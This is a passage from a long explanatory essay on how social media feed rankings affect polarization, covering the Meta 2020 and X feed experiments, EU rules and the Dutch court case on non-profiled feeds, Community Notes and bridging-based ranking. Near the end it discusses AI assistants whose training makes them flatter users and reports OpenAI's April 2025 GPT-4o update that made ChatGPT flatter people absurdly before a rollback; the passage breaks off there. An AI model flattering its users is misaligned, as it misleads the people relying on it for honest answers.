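*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics and Meta researchers ran together during the 2020 US presidential election. The sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The team recruited them in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual ranked one. Participants answered up to five surveys and shared data on their platform activity.

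People used the platforms less with a chronological feed. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, or about a fifth less than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives a fall of 73 per cent, which seems to be a misreading of the same figures. Iyer also reports that people moved some of their time to other platforms, with use of TikTok rising by 36 per cent and YouTube by 20 per cent.

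The mix of posts changed as well. The percentages in the change columns are relative to the share in the feed.

| Kind of content | Average share, Facebook | Change when chronological | Average share, Instagram | Change when chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

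On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half and raised content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, to about 4.4 per cent of the feed. Users also saw less from sources that shared their politics (48.1 per cent of the feed instead of 53.7) and slightly less from the opposing side (18.7 instead of 20.7). They saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

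Untrustworthy content probably rose partly because a chronological feed has no scores, so it discards a platform's demotions along with its bonuses for engagement. It also rewards whoever posts most. A commentary in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that Facebook's stock of available posts only makes sense with ranking, since sorting by time mixes friends' posts with those from every group and page a user has joined and doesn't penalize "hyper-active attention seekers".

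Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed did not significantly change how far apart people stood on issues, or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the opposing one. They had expected it to reduce polarization. Political knowledge and reported turnout did not change significantly either. Jennifer Pan, one of the lead researchers, concluded that a chronological feed is "no silver bullet".

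Three months may be too short to change attitudes in the middle of a presidential campaign, as Guess and colleagues acknowledge. The participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that a ranking also changes what people write, which an experiment that switches a small sample cannot measure. Publishers had adapted to Facebook's 2018 formula within months, but Guess and colleagues' experiment gave them no reason to adapt again. In the *Engagement* study, Twitter users rated their feelings after reading individual tweets, and the tweets picked by the ranking left them colder towards the other side than those from a chronological timeline. A ranked feed can evidently affect people's feelings for a moment, but it is much less clear whether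 that builds into a lasting attitude.

### The ranked feed in the comparison

Facebook changed its ranked feed during the experiment by introducing emergency demotions for the election in October and November 2020, so participants who kept the ranked feed saw its usual version for only part of the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported this. If the ranked feed contained unusually little misinformation that autumn, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison than in an ordinary year.

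To estimate the difference, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that records how often Facebook users viewed links to news articles. They sorted more than a thousand outlets by their reliability ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and followed weekly views for a year around the experiment. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was around 24 per cent lower. NewsGuard's ratings gave similar results.

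For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed in the experiment had about 59, so the switch raised untrustworthy content by 69 per cent. The emergency measures could have inflated this figure. The 24 per cent fall began 40 days into the 91-day experiment. If the measures caused all of it, a rough calculation gives about 68 posts for the ordinary ranked feed and a rise of 46 per cent. If they were also in force throughout, the ordinary ranked feed would have had about 78 posts (59 ÷ 0.76) and the rise would have been 29 per cent, so the chronological feed would still have shown people more from untrustworthy sources.

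Facebook's measures may not explain all of the 24 per cent fall, because the low period includes the four weeks or so before 6 January, when most of the known measures were off. Bagchi and colleagues also note that the periods overlap imperfectly, that a surge of election misinformation may have affected the estimate, and that the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with at least two reports against it, whereas Bagchi and colleagues counted only links to news outlets with poor ratings.

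Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their defence holds for the experiment itself, because both groups were studied over the same weeks and random assignment makes the difference between them a fair measure of the chronological feed against the feed Facebook was then running. The experiment does not show how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's ordinary ranking, which is what most readers wanted to know. Their article had also warned that another ranking system might have given other results, but that is a poor substitute for saying that the system changed halfway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, objects that none of the partnership's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

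The researchers had registered their design in advance, but Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms register nothing. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to scrutinise it, thought the studies were rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (quoted in Iyer). An experiment that didn't need the platform's cooperation would avoid part of this problem.

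### Turning X's algorithm on and off

X offers both kinds of feed in separate tabs, "For you" and "Following", so researchers can run such an experiment by paying people to stay on one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did this with active American users in the summer of 2023, a few months after Twitter published its ranking code. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, 4,965 of whom completed the roughly seven-week study.

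Before the experiment began, 76 per cent of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so they could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who started on the chronological feed and of turning it off for people who started on the algorithmic feed. Everyone in the Meta study had been using a ranked feed, so Guess and colleagues could test only the effect of turning it off.

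Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. That would move someone in the middle past about 5 per cent of the other participants. Turning the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization.

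| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

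After seven weeks, people who had newly switched to the algorithmic feed answered much like those who had been using it all along, while the answers of people who left it hardly changed. About 3,760 participants started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one, so a small sample cannot explain why the leavers' answers stayed the same. A shift of 0.12 in the other direction would almost certainly have been detectable in the larger group.

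Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists, and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People new to the algorithmic feed then began following more conservative accounts, especially activists' accounts. Those who turned the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

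A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so switching to it removes the platform's ranking immediately but keeps any follows that the ranking led to. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, and the algorithm leads her to follow five activists who each post ten times a day. If she goes back to the chronological feed, it will contain 150 posts a day, a third of them from the activists. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm had raised the share of posts from conservative accounts by 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent.

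This may also explain why the Meta study found no effect on attitudes. Other experiments have paid people to deactivate their accounts, which removes both the ranking and the posts of people they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. A similar experiment before the 2020 election lowered reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

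The explanation is plausible but not proven. Gauthier and colleagues never turned the algorithm on for someone and then off again, so they infer the persistence by comparing two groups of people who had chosen their own starting feeds. People on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and had changed a default setting. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that a trait they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could account for some of it. Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on following, is that people who have held an opinion for years need more than seven weeks to give it up.

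Compliance is a smaller worry. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on self-reports for most participants, and 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check those with the browser extension, and 89 per cent were on the right feed. People who ignored their assignment would normally make the effects look smaller. A bigger problem is the modest number of people who began on the chronological feed, which makes the estimates for turning the algorithm on imprecise. The results also seem to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

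The direction of the shift may be peculiar to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever engaged people, which at that time happened to be conservative content. Elsewhere the same design might favour another side. The effect of a chronological feed on political content also differed between the two experiments. On Facebook it had more political content than the ranked feed, while on X it had less, at 46.5 per cent of posts compared with 50.2 per cent. Sorting by time removes the effects of the ranking it replaces, good or bad, so nobody can predict what the switch will do without knowing that ranking.

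### The legal right to a feed without profiling

European law already requires something close to this switch. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to offer an option without profiling for each of its recommender systems. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like or do. Sorting by time is the obvious way to comply, though not the only one. Under Article 27(3), users must be able to select and change their preferred option with a control they can reach directly and easily.

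Facebook and Instagram had such an option in 2025, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken both articles. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) summarises the court's reasoning that making people choose again each time they open an app causes "choice fatigue", and that tapping on another section is not a decision to return to a profiled feed.

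The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easier to find for Dutch users, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The deadline was before the Dutch election of 29 October. Meta replied that the work would take at least six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. On 28 October the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, after the election but only about three months after the ruling, far sooner than it had said was possible. Some 4 per cent of users had to wait until mid-March while it dealt with bugs.

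Meta then dropped most of its appeal. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026) records that Meta no longer contested the breach in those proceedings but reserved its objections for a full trial. The court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, a tenth of what Bits of Freedom had requested. It rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that the small arrow leading to Instagram's other feed was too obscure. Bits of Freedom (2026) states that most Dutch users can now choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological feed of accounts they follow.

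Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The ruling was still pending at the end of July, according to Fabbri. If Meta wins, it may return Dutch users to the version used in the rest of the EU. Meta argues that the matter belongs to the European Commission, not national courts. The Commission is the main enforcer of the Act against such platforms, but it has not explained in detail what Article 27(3) requires.

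A law can require this switch because a court can describe it without deciding which posts deserve attention. A rule that limited the coefficient for replies would be obsolete after the next redesign, and outsiders could hardly check it. Anyone with an account can check whether an app still shows the newest posts first after they close and reopen it. The platform already has the information it needs to sort by time, and one user's choice doesn't change anyone else's feed. Platforms can also keep their profiled feeds for people who prefer them, which probably makes such a law easier to pass.

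The Dutch court relied on users' autonomy and their freedom to gather information, and a reader exercises both even by choosing a feed with more untrustworthy content. Judges and legislators can therefore support a right to choose a chronological feed without believing that it is better for people. But that right changes the feed only for people who use it. Only a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had chosen the chronological feed themselves, and in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for outside experts to help it find out how often people switch. Neither article addresses the list of followed accounts. A platform could show users which accounts they followed while the algorithm was on and offer to unfollow them, but none of these experiments tried that.

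### Looking for a neutral setting in an assistant

A similar law for AI assistants would need a default that a court could describe just as simply. Sorting by time works for feeds because the posts and their timestamps exist before the platform ranks anything. An assistant's answers do not exist until the model writes them, so the developer cannot remove the model and show the answers in a simpler order.

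An assistant can easily pass Article 38's test, since a developer can offer a version that keeps no record of the user and ignores earlier conversations. But if training has made the model flatter people, this version will flatter them too, because the tendency is in the weights, which are the same for every user. Removing the profile takes away much of the basis on which a ranked feed chooses posts for a particular person, but it barely changes an assistant's general manner. Removing the system prompt also leaves the trained tendency in place, and may make the assistant behave worse if the prompt contained instructions that limited a fault, much as switching to a chronological feed removes the platform's demotions.

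The formula for reinforcement learning does contain something like a switch. If the developer sets every reward to zero, the factor exp(r/β) becomes 1 for every answer, which leaves the reference model. In the earlier illustration, this model still flattered the user 30 per cent of the time, and that figure isn't neutral, because it depends on the example answers the developer chose. The developer would also have to keep the reference model running as a separate service, and it would lack whatever the trained model had learned from the rewards about accuracy and safety. The pre-trained model is free of both the rewards and the example answers, but it answers questions too inconsistently to serve as a default.

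The part of the Dutch order about lasting choices would be easier to apply to AI assistants. A law could require developers to let users set an assistant's manner, for instance by asking it not to flatter them, and to keep that setting across conversations. An inspector could then confirm that the service had stored the instruction and placed it before every conversation. Depending on its training, the model might still not follow the instruction, so someone would have to test its answers.

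## Ranking posts by agreement across political divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Sorting by time removes a platform's judgement of what deserves attention, whereas bridging replaces it with a different judgement. If one post gets a hundred likes from one political camp and another gets a hundred likes spread across two, an ordinary scoring formula gives both the same score, but a bridging formula ranks the second higher.

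Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) made the general case for the idea in *Bridging Systems*. They use the term "bridging systems" for anything that builds understanding and trust across divides, allowing productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. Their examples include social media feeds, online tools for collecting group opinions, and facilitated meetings. They see all of these as ways of allocating attention. A facilitator does this by choosing who speaks next, and a feed does it by choosing which post goes on top.

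On this view, a platform cannot avoid taking a position, because users have time for only a few of the available posts. If it favors posts that draw reactions, people who want an audience learn to provoke, as one Polish party said it had after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. Favoring posts that both camps value gives the same people a reason to write for readers outside their own camp. A fierce argument about abortion could still do well in a bridging feed if people on both sides found it worth reading, since the aim is not to make everyone agree.

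### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, the best-known bridging algorithm in use, scores notes attached to posts rather than ranking the posts themselves. Twitter launched it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers attach a short note to a post they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the note as helpful or not, and the public sees it only if its score is high enough. At first a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful". That rule works badly when most raters share the same politics, and an organised group can exploit it.

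Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they built at Twitter. It predicts how each rater u will rate each note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more lenient or strict this rater is than others. f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note's own term, i_n, represents any helpfulness that neither leniency nor shared politics can explain. The algorithm uses i_n alone as the note's score.

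For example, suppose fifty people rate two notes. Forty-five are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and five are on the right, with a viewpoint of +1. All are equally lenient, with μ + i_u equal to 0.5.

| | Helpful, left (of 45) | Helpful, right (of 5) | Helpful overall | Viewpoint f_n | Note's own term i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 45 | 0 | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bridging note | 36 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

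For the partisan note, the model has to predict 1 on the left and 0 on the right. A viewpoint of −0.5 gives both predictions, since 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0, which leaves the note's own term, i_n, at 0. Four fifths of each side like the bridging note, so its viewpoint is 0 and its i_n is 0.3, the difference between 0.5 and 0.8. With a threshold between 0 and 0.3, the new algorithm publishes the bridging note and holds back the partisan one, whereas the old rule would have done the opposite.

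The real algorithm has no labels for which raters are on the left. It estimates all the terms together from the ratings, which in the first 45 weeks came from 7,544 raters and covered some 15,000 notes. It fits those ratings closely while penalizing large values, and it penalizes i_n more heavily than the viewpoint terms. If the 45 raters on the left approve a note and nobody on the right has rated it, either quality or slant could explain the approval. With a penalty five times as heavy on i_n, the model would attribute about 0.42 of the approval to slant and only 0.08 to the note itself. To get a high i_n, a note therefore needs support from people who could be expected to dislike it.

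Wojcik and colleagues found that their algorithm was better than the 84 per cent rule at picking notes that people of different parties considered helpful. People who saw the notes were also significantly less likely to like or reshare the posts underneath. The company was testing its own product, but outsiders can check more of it than usual. A public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, points out that X publishes the algorithm together with the notes and ratings. Meta has since started its own version. According to its *Community Notes* page, people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful before it appears.

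X can change the formula or the threshold without retraining the network that ranks its feed. But a note has no effect until enough people from both sides have rated it, and by then a false post may have reached most of the people who will see it. Critics complained about this delay, and in November 2025 X began piloting a new way to combine the ratings.

### Choosing which divide to bridge

Any measure of agreement between groups depends on the choice of groups. Democrats and Republicans can agree on a post that still divides people by region, race or religion. For example, suppose a platform has 40 users: ten urban Democrats, ten urban Republicans, ten rural Democrats and ten rural Republicans. If all 20 urban users and no rural users like post A, while five users from each of the four groups like post B, both posts get ten likes from each party. A formula that uses only party cannot distinguish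 them, even though post A has no rural support.

Existing tools such as Polis and Remesh are open to this objection because they rely on a single division of the participants. Polis, an online platform that informed Taiwan's policy on ride-sharing, groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and scores each comment by multiplying its approval rates in the different groups. Remesh, which the United Nations used in Libya, usually starts from groups that the organisers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and uses the lowest approval rate among them as the score.

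In 2026 Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging*, proposed letting the votes themselves supply the divisions. Every comment y splits the participants into those who approve of it and those who do not. To score a comment x, they measure its approval on both sides of each split and average the results:

B(x) = (1/m) × Σ b(approval of x among approvers of y, approval of x among the rest)

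Here m is the number of comments y, and b is a rule for combining the two rates into one number, such as Polis's product or Remesh's minimum. In the example, one comment might divide the 40 people by party and another into urban and rural. With the product rule, post A scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the party split and 1 × 0 = 0 on the urban-rural split, for an average of 0.125. Post B scores 0.25 on both, for an average of 0.25, so it ranks higher.

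Blair and colleagues proved that an average of this form is the only measure that meets three conditions. Scores from two separate sets of comments must combine in proportion to the size of the sets, and neither relabeling the voters nor duplicating every voter can change the scores.

The conditions do not determine the choice of b, which affects which pattern of approval scores highest. Blair and colleagues give the case of 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, with 60 people approving a comment. Remesh's minimum is highest when 60 per cent of each group approve. Polis's product is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is everyone in the small group and fewer than half of the large one. Either could be called the more even split, since the first equalises approval rates and the second equalises the number of supporters.

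One of the measures they recommend, pairwise disagreement, doesn't require dividing people into groups. It takes every pair of people who approve of a comment and adds up the share of other comments on which the two differ. Post A's supporters include 100 pairs from opposite parties, and each pair differs on one of the two dividing comments, so the total is 50. The total for Post B is 100. In tests on votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, the new measures also handled missing votes much better than Polis's method, which matters because most participants vote on only a few comments.

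This answers the objection that a designer must pick the groups, but the result now depends partly on which comments people submit. Each comment counts equally in the average, so a dispute raised in 40 near-identical comments has 40 times the influence of one raised in a single comment. A campaign could exploit this by flooding the discussion. Community Notes avoids fixed groups by instead placing raters and notes in a continuous space of viewpoints. But it can only allow for disagreements that its viewpoint terms capture, and these seem to fall mostly along an ideological spectrum.

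### Demoting hostile posts on X

None of this shows that a different ranking would improve relations between parties. Testing that requires changing what people see on a real platform, and until recently researchers could do this only with the company's help or by using settings it already offered, such as a chronological feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used a browser extension instead. When a participant opened X's For You feed on a computer, the extension intercepted the posts X had sent and passed them to the researchers' server, which reordered them before they appeared on screen. The researchers had no access to X's network or coefficients, which stayed the same.

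The experiment demoted divisive posts rather than promoting posts that both sides like. In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased judgements of political facts. The server treated posts with at least four of the eight features as hostile and demoted them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

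The 1,256 people who completed the study were American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had at least some politics in their feeds. The study ran in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. Everyone's feed stayed unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven days, some of the 727 people in one experiment had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, while the rest kept the original order. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the server added a few hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics.

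The day after the week of treatment ended, participants rated the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but chance is less likely to produce two effects in opposite and predicted directions. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. That comparison is generous, because the ratings were taken only a day after treatment and nobody knows how long the change lasted. The survey question also covered only the opposing party, so the result captures one half of affective polarization, which is the gap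 between people's feelings toward their own party and the other.

Demoting hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91 per cent, but people's feelings warmed by only two degrees. Surprisingly, promoting those posts had an effect of about the same size, although it raised exposure by only 23 per cent. This may be because the extra posts came from the reader's own side.

In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling less angry, by 5 points out of 100, and less sad, by nearly 4, but neither difference appeared in the survey afterwards. Time on X, likes, reposts and replies did not change significantly, though the study was too small to rule out modest losses. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their feed. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still see the demoted posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that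 they had taken care not to remove any posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

### Five rankers on three platforms

A much larger experiment examined effects over time and on other platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, released in March 2026, Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They chose three through a competition judged by academics and added two of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American adults, with between 1,300 and 1,450 people using each ranking and about 2,700 in a control group that kept the platforms' own order.

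This team also used a browser extension. It usually took the first 50 or so posts that a platform sent and returned them within half a second or so of extra processing, with the same delay for the control group. The rankers worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by the average of six qualities that a classifier looked for in the text, namely reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The classifiers came from Jigsaw, a unit of Google.
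- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started from the same average and subtracted half a score for manipulative rhetoric, such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and half a score for toxicity, such as insults and threats.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that upset expectations about the parties, for instance that Texas produces more solar power than California.
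- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both an average Democrat and an average Republican to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed, and matched them to topics the user already read about.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* scores posts with a weighted sum, as X does, but it uses qualities of the text instead of predicted reactions. The researchers set its coefficients by hand, and the formula subtracts half of a post's scores for manipulative rhetoric and toxicity from its score for bridging. An angry but well-argued post that scores 0.4 for bridging, 0.5 for manipulative rhetoric and 0.3 for toxicity gets a total of 0.4 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0. A duller post with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.2 and ranks above it.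 Without the subtractions, the angry post would rank first. A developer could score an assistant's candidate answers in a similar way before showing one.

Stray and colleagues pooled the five rankers, as they had registered in advance. Together, the rankers lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which is significant at the 5 per cent level. The index combines people's feelings towards the two parties with how comfortable they are having friends in each. The gap between their feelings towards the two parties fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, from an average of around 40. This change alone is just short of significant, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 3 degrees to almost no change. People seemed to grow a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own, so some of the reduction may have come from liking their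 own side less.

The table gives the changes for each ranker. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
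| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

*Diverse Approval* comes closest to what Ovadya and Thorburn proposed, and Thorburn was on the team that built it. Of the five rankers, it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, too small to distinguish from zero. This counts somewhat against the theory but doesn't refute it. The ranker relied on a language model's predictions of what average partisans would value, and the team never systematically checked those predictions against the views of actual Democrats and Republicans. It also used only the division between the two parties. All five estimates were reductions in polarization, and they are close enough that their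 order could be due to chance.

The two rankers with significant effects worked differently. *Add News* added posts without demoting any, while *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* only reordered existing posts. The plain *Uprank Bridging* ranker had no significant effect, so demoting hostile posts may matter more than promoting constructive ones, as Piccardi and colleagues' results would suggest, though the difference between the two Jigsaw-based rankers is not itself statistically significant.

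Users reported slightly worse experiences. They answered four questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. An index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Both put posts from strangers into people's feeds, and Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that posts that contradict a reader's beliefs can be unpleasant. *Add News* was among the best rankers for polarization but among the worst for user experience.

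The study found no significant effect on well-being, empathy towards the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even *Add News*, which its designers meant to inform people, did not significantly change their knowledge. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, though Stray and colleagues had listed it only as a secondary outcome.

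### Time spent on the platforms

Re-ranking reduced the time participants spent on Facebook on their computers by 0.37 minutes a day, or roughly 7 per cent, and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, or roughly 11 per cent. On X, it increased time by 0.32 minutes a day, also about 11 per cent. If platforms had already tuned their feeds to hold people as long as possible, any outside change should have reduced time on all three. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking that is better for society need not be worse for business.

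The pooled figures may not describe all five rankers, however, because on every platform they are almost identical to the figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. A likely explanation is that those two rankers started on 6 September and the other three in October, while the statistical model compares people on the same date who are equally far from their starting dates. The control group's starting dates fitted the September rankers, so the October ones probably contributed almost nothing to the estimate. A plain average of the five separate results gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.13 on X. *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by half a minute, about a sixth. The claim that a better ranking can keep people on X longer still holds for some rankers, especially *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, but not for bridging in general.

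### What a platform-wide version might do

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform that used such a ranking for everyone would reduce polarization more than they did, partly because their extension could not re-rank posts in mobile apps. Participants had to do at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer, so up to 70 per cent of a participant's use may have been unaffected. If a typical participant did half her reading on a phone, and the effect grows in proportion to the reading covered, covering both devices would increase the effect from 1.5 degrees to 3. A platform could also choose from all its posts, whereas the extension mostly rearranged a few dozen that the platform had already selected.

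They put more weight on other people's behaviour. Friends who become less hostile may share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists may change how they write once hostility stops bringing them attention. Facebook's experience after 2018 makes the change among politicians and journalists plausible, but people can also adapt in ways that defeat a ranking. During the experiment, no author had a reason to write for the classifiers. If Facebook adopted them, a campaign could open an attack on its opponents with a moving personal story to get a higher score. One of Jigsaw's classifiers, meant to detect nuance, responded mostly to the length of a comment. Stray and colleagues dropped it before the trial, but on a live platform users would have discovered the flaw themselves.

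The sample also calls for caution. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but the analysis excludes some 7,700 of them, mostly because they removed it within a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so the comparison is probably fair, but it describes unusually patient users. About 62 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, although the effect on polarization was about the same for the rest. Among participants who had not used X before the trial, the estimated effect was roughly half as large and not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether the result extends to people who use only Facebook or Reddit.

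Google Jigsaw helped to pay for the experiment, in particular for the two rankers built on its own classifiers. Several of the authors worked there, although the article declares no competing interests. One of the Jigsaw-based rankers had no significant effect on polarization, and *Add News*, which used none of Jigsaw's classifiers, did as well as the other, so the results do not appear to be slanted in Jigsaw's favor. The registered plan also limited the team's choice of what to report. Still, the two experiments that found less hostility share two authors, Martin Saveski and Michael Bernstein, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

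Even a doubled effect would be small. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce partisan hostility moved scores on the same scale by an average of 5.4 degrees, although most of those attempts were single sessions whose effects may fade. Rankings have an advantage because platforms can leave them on. Stray and colleagues ran their final survey while their rankers were still running, and Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people a day after theirs stopped. A platform can quickly restore its old ranking, but neither experiment shows whether users' earlier feelings would then return.

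A reader could also install such an extension and reorder her own feed without asking X or Facebook, though only on a computer and only while the platform's web pages remain compatible with it. For everyone else, the company still decides how posts are ranked. On desktop use alone, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* raised time on X by about 16 per cent and lowered time on Facebook by about 7 per cent. X could therefore easily accept the ranking, but Facebook would lose the kind of engagement that Zuckerberg declined to give up in 2020.

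## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly. The company had no coefficient for flattery to lower, so it first rewrote the system prompt and then restored the previous model. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

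### From release to rollback

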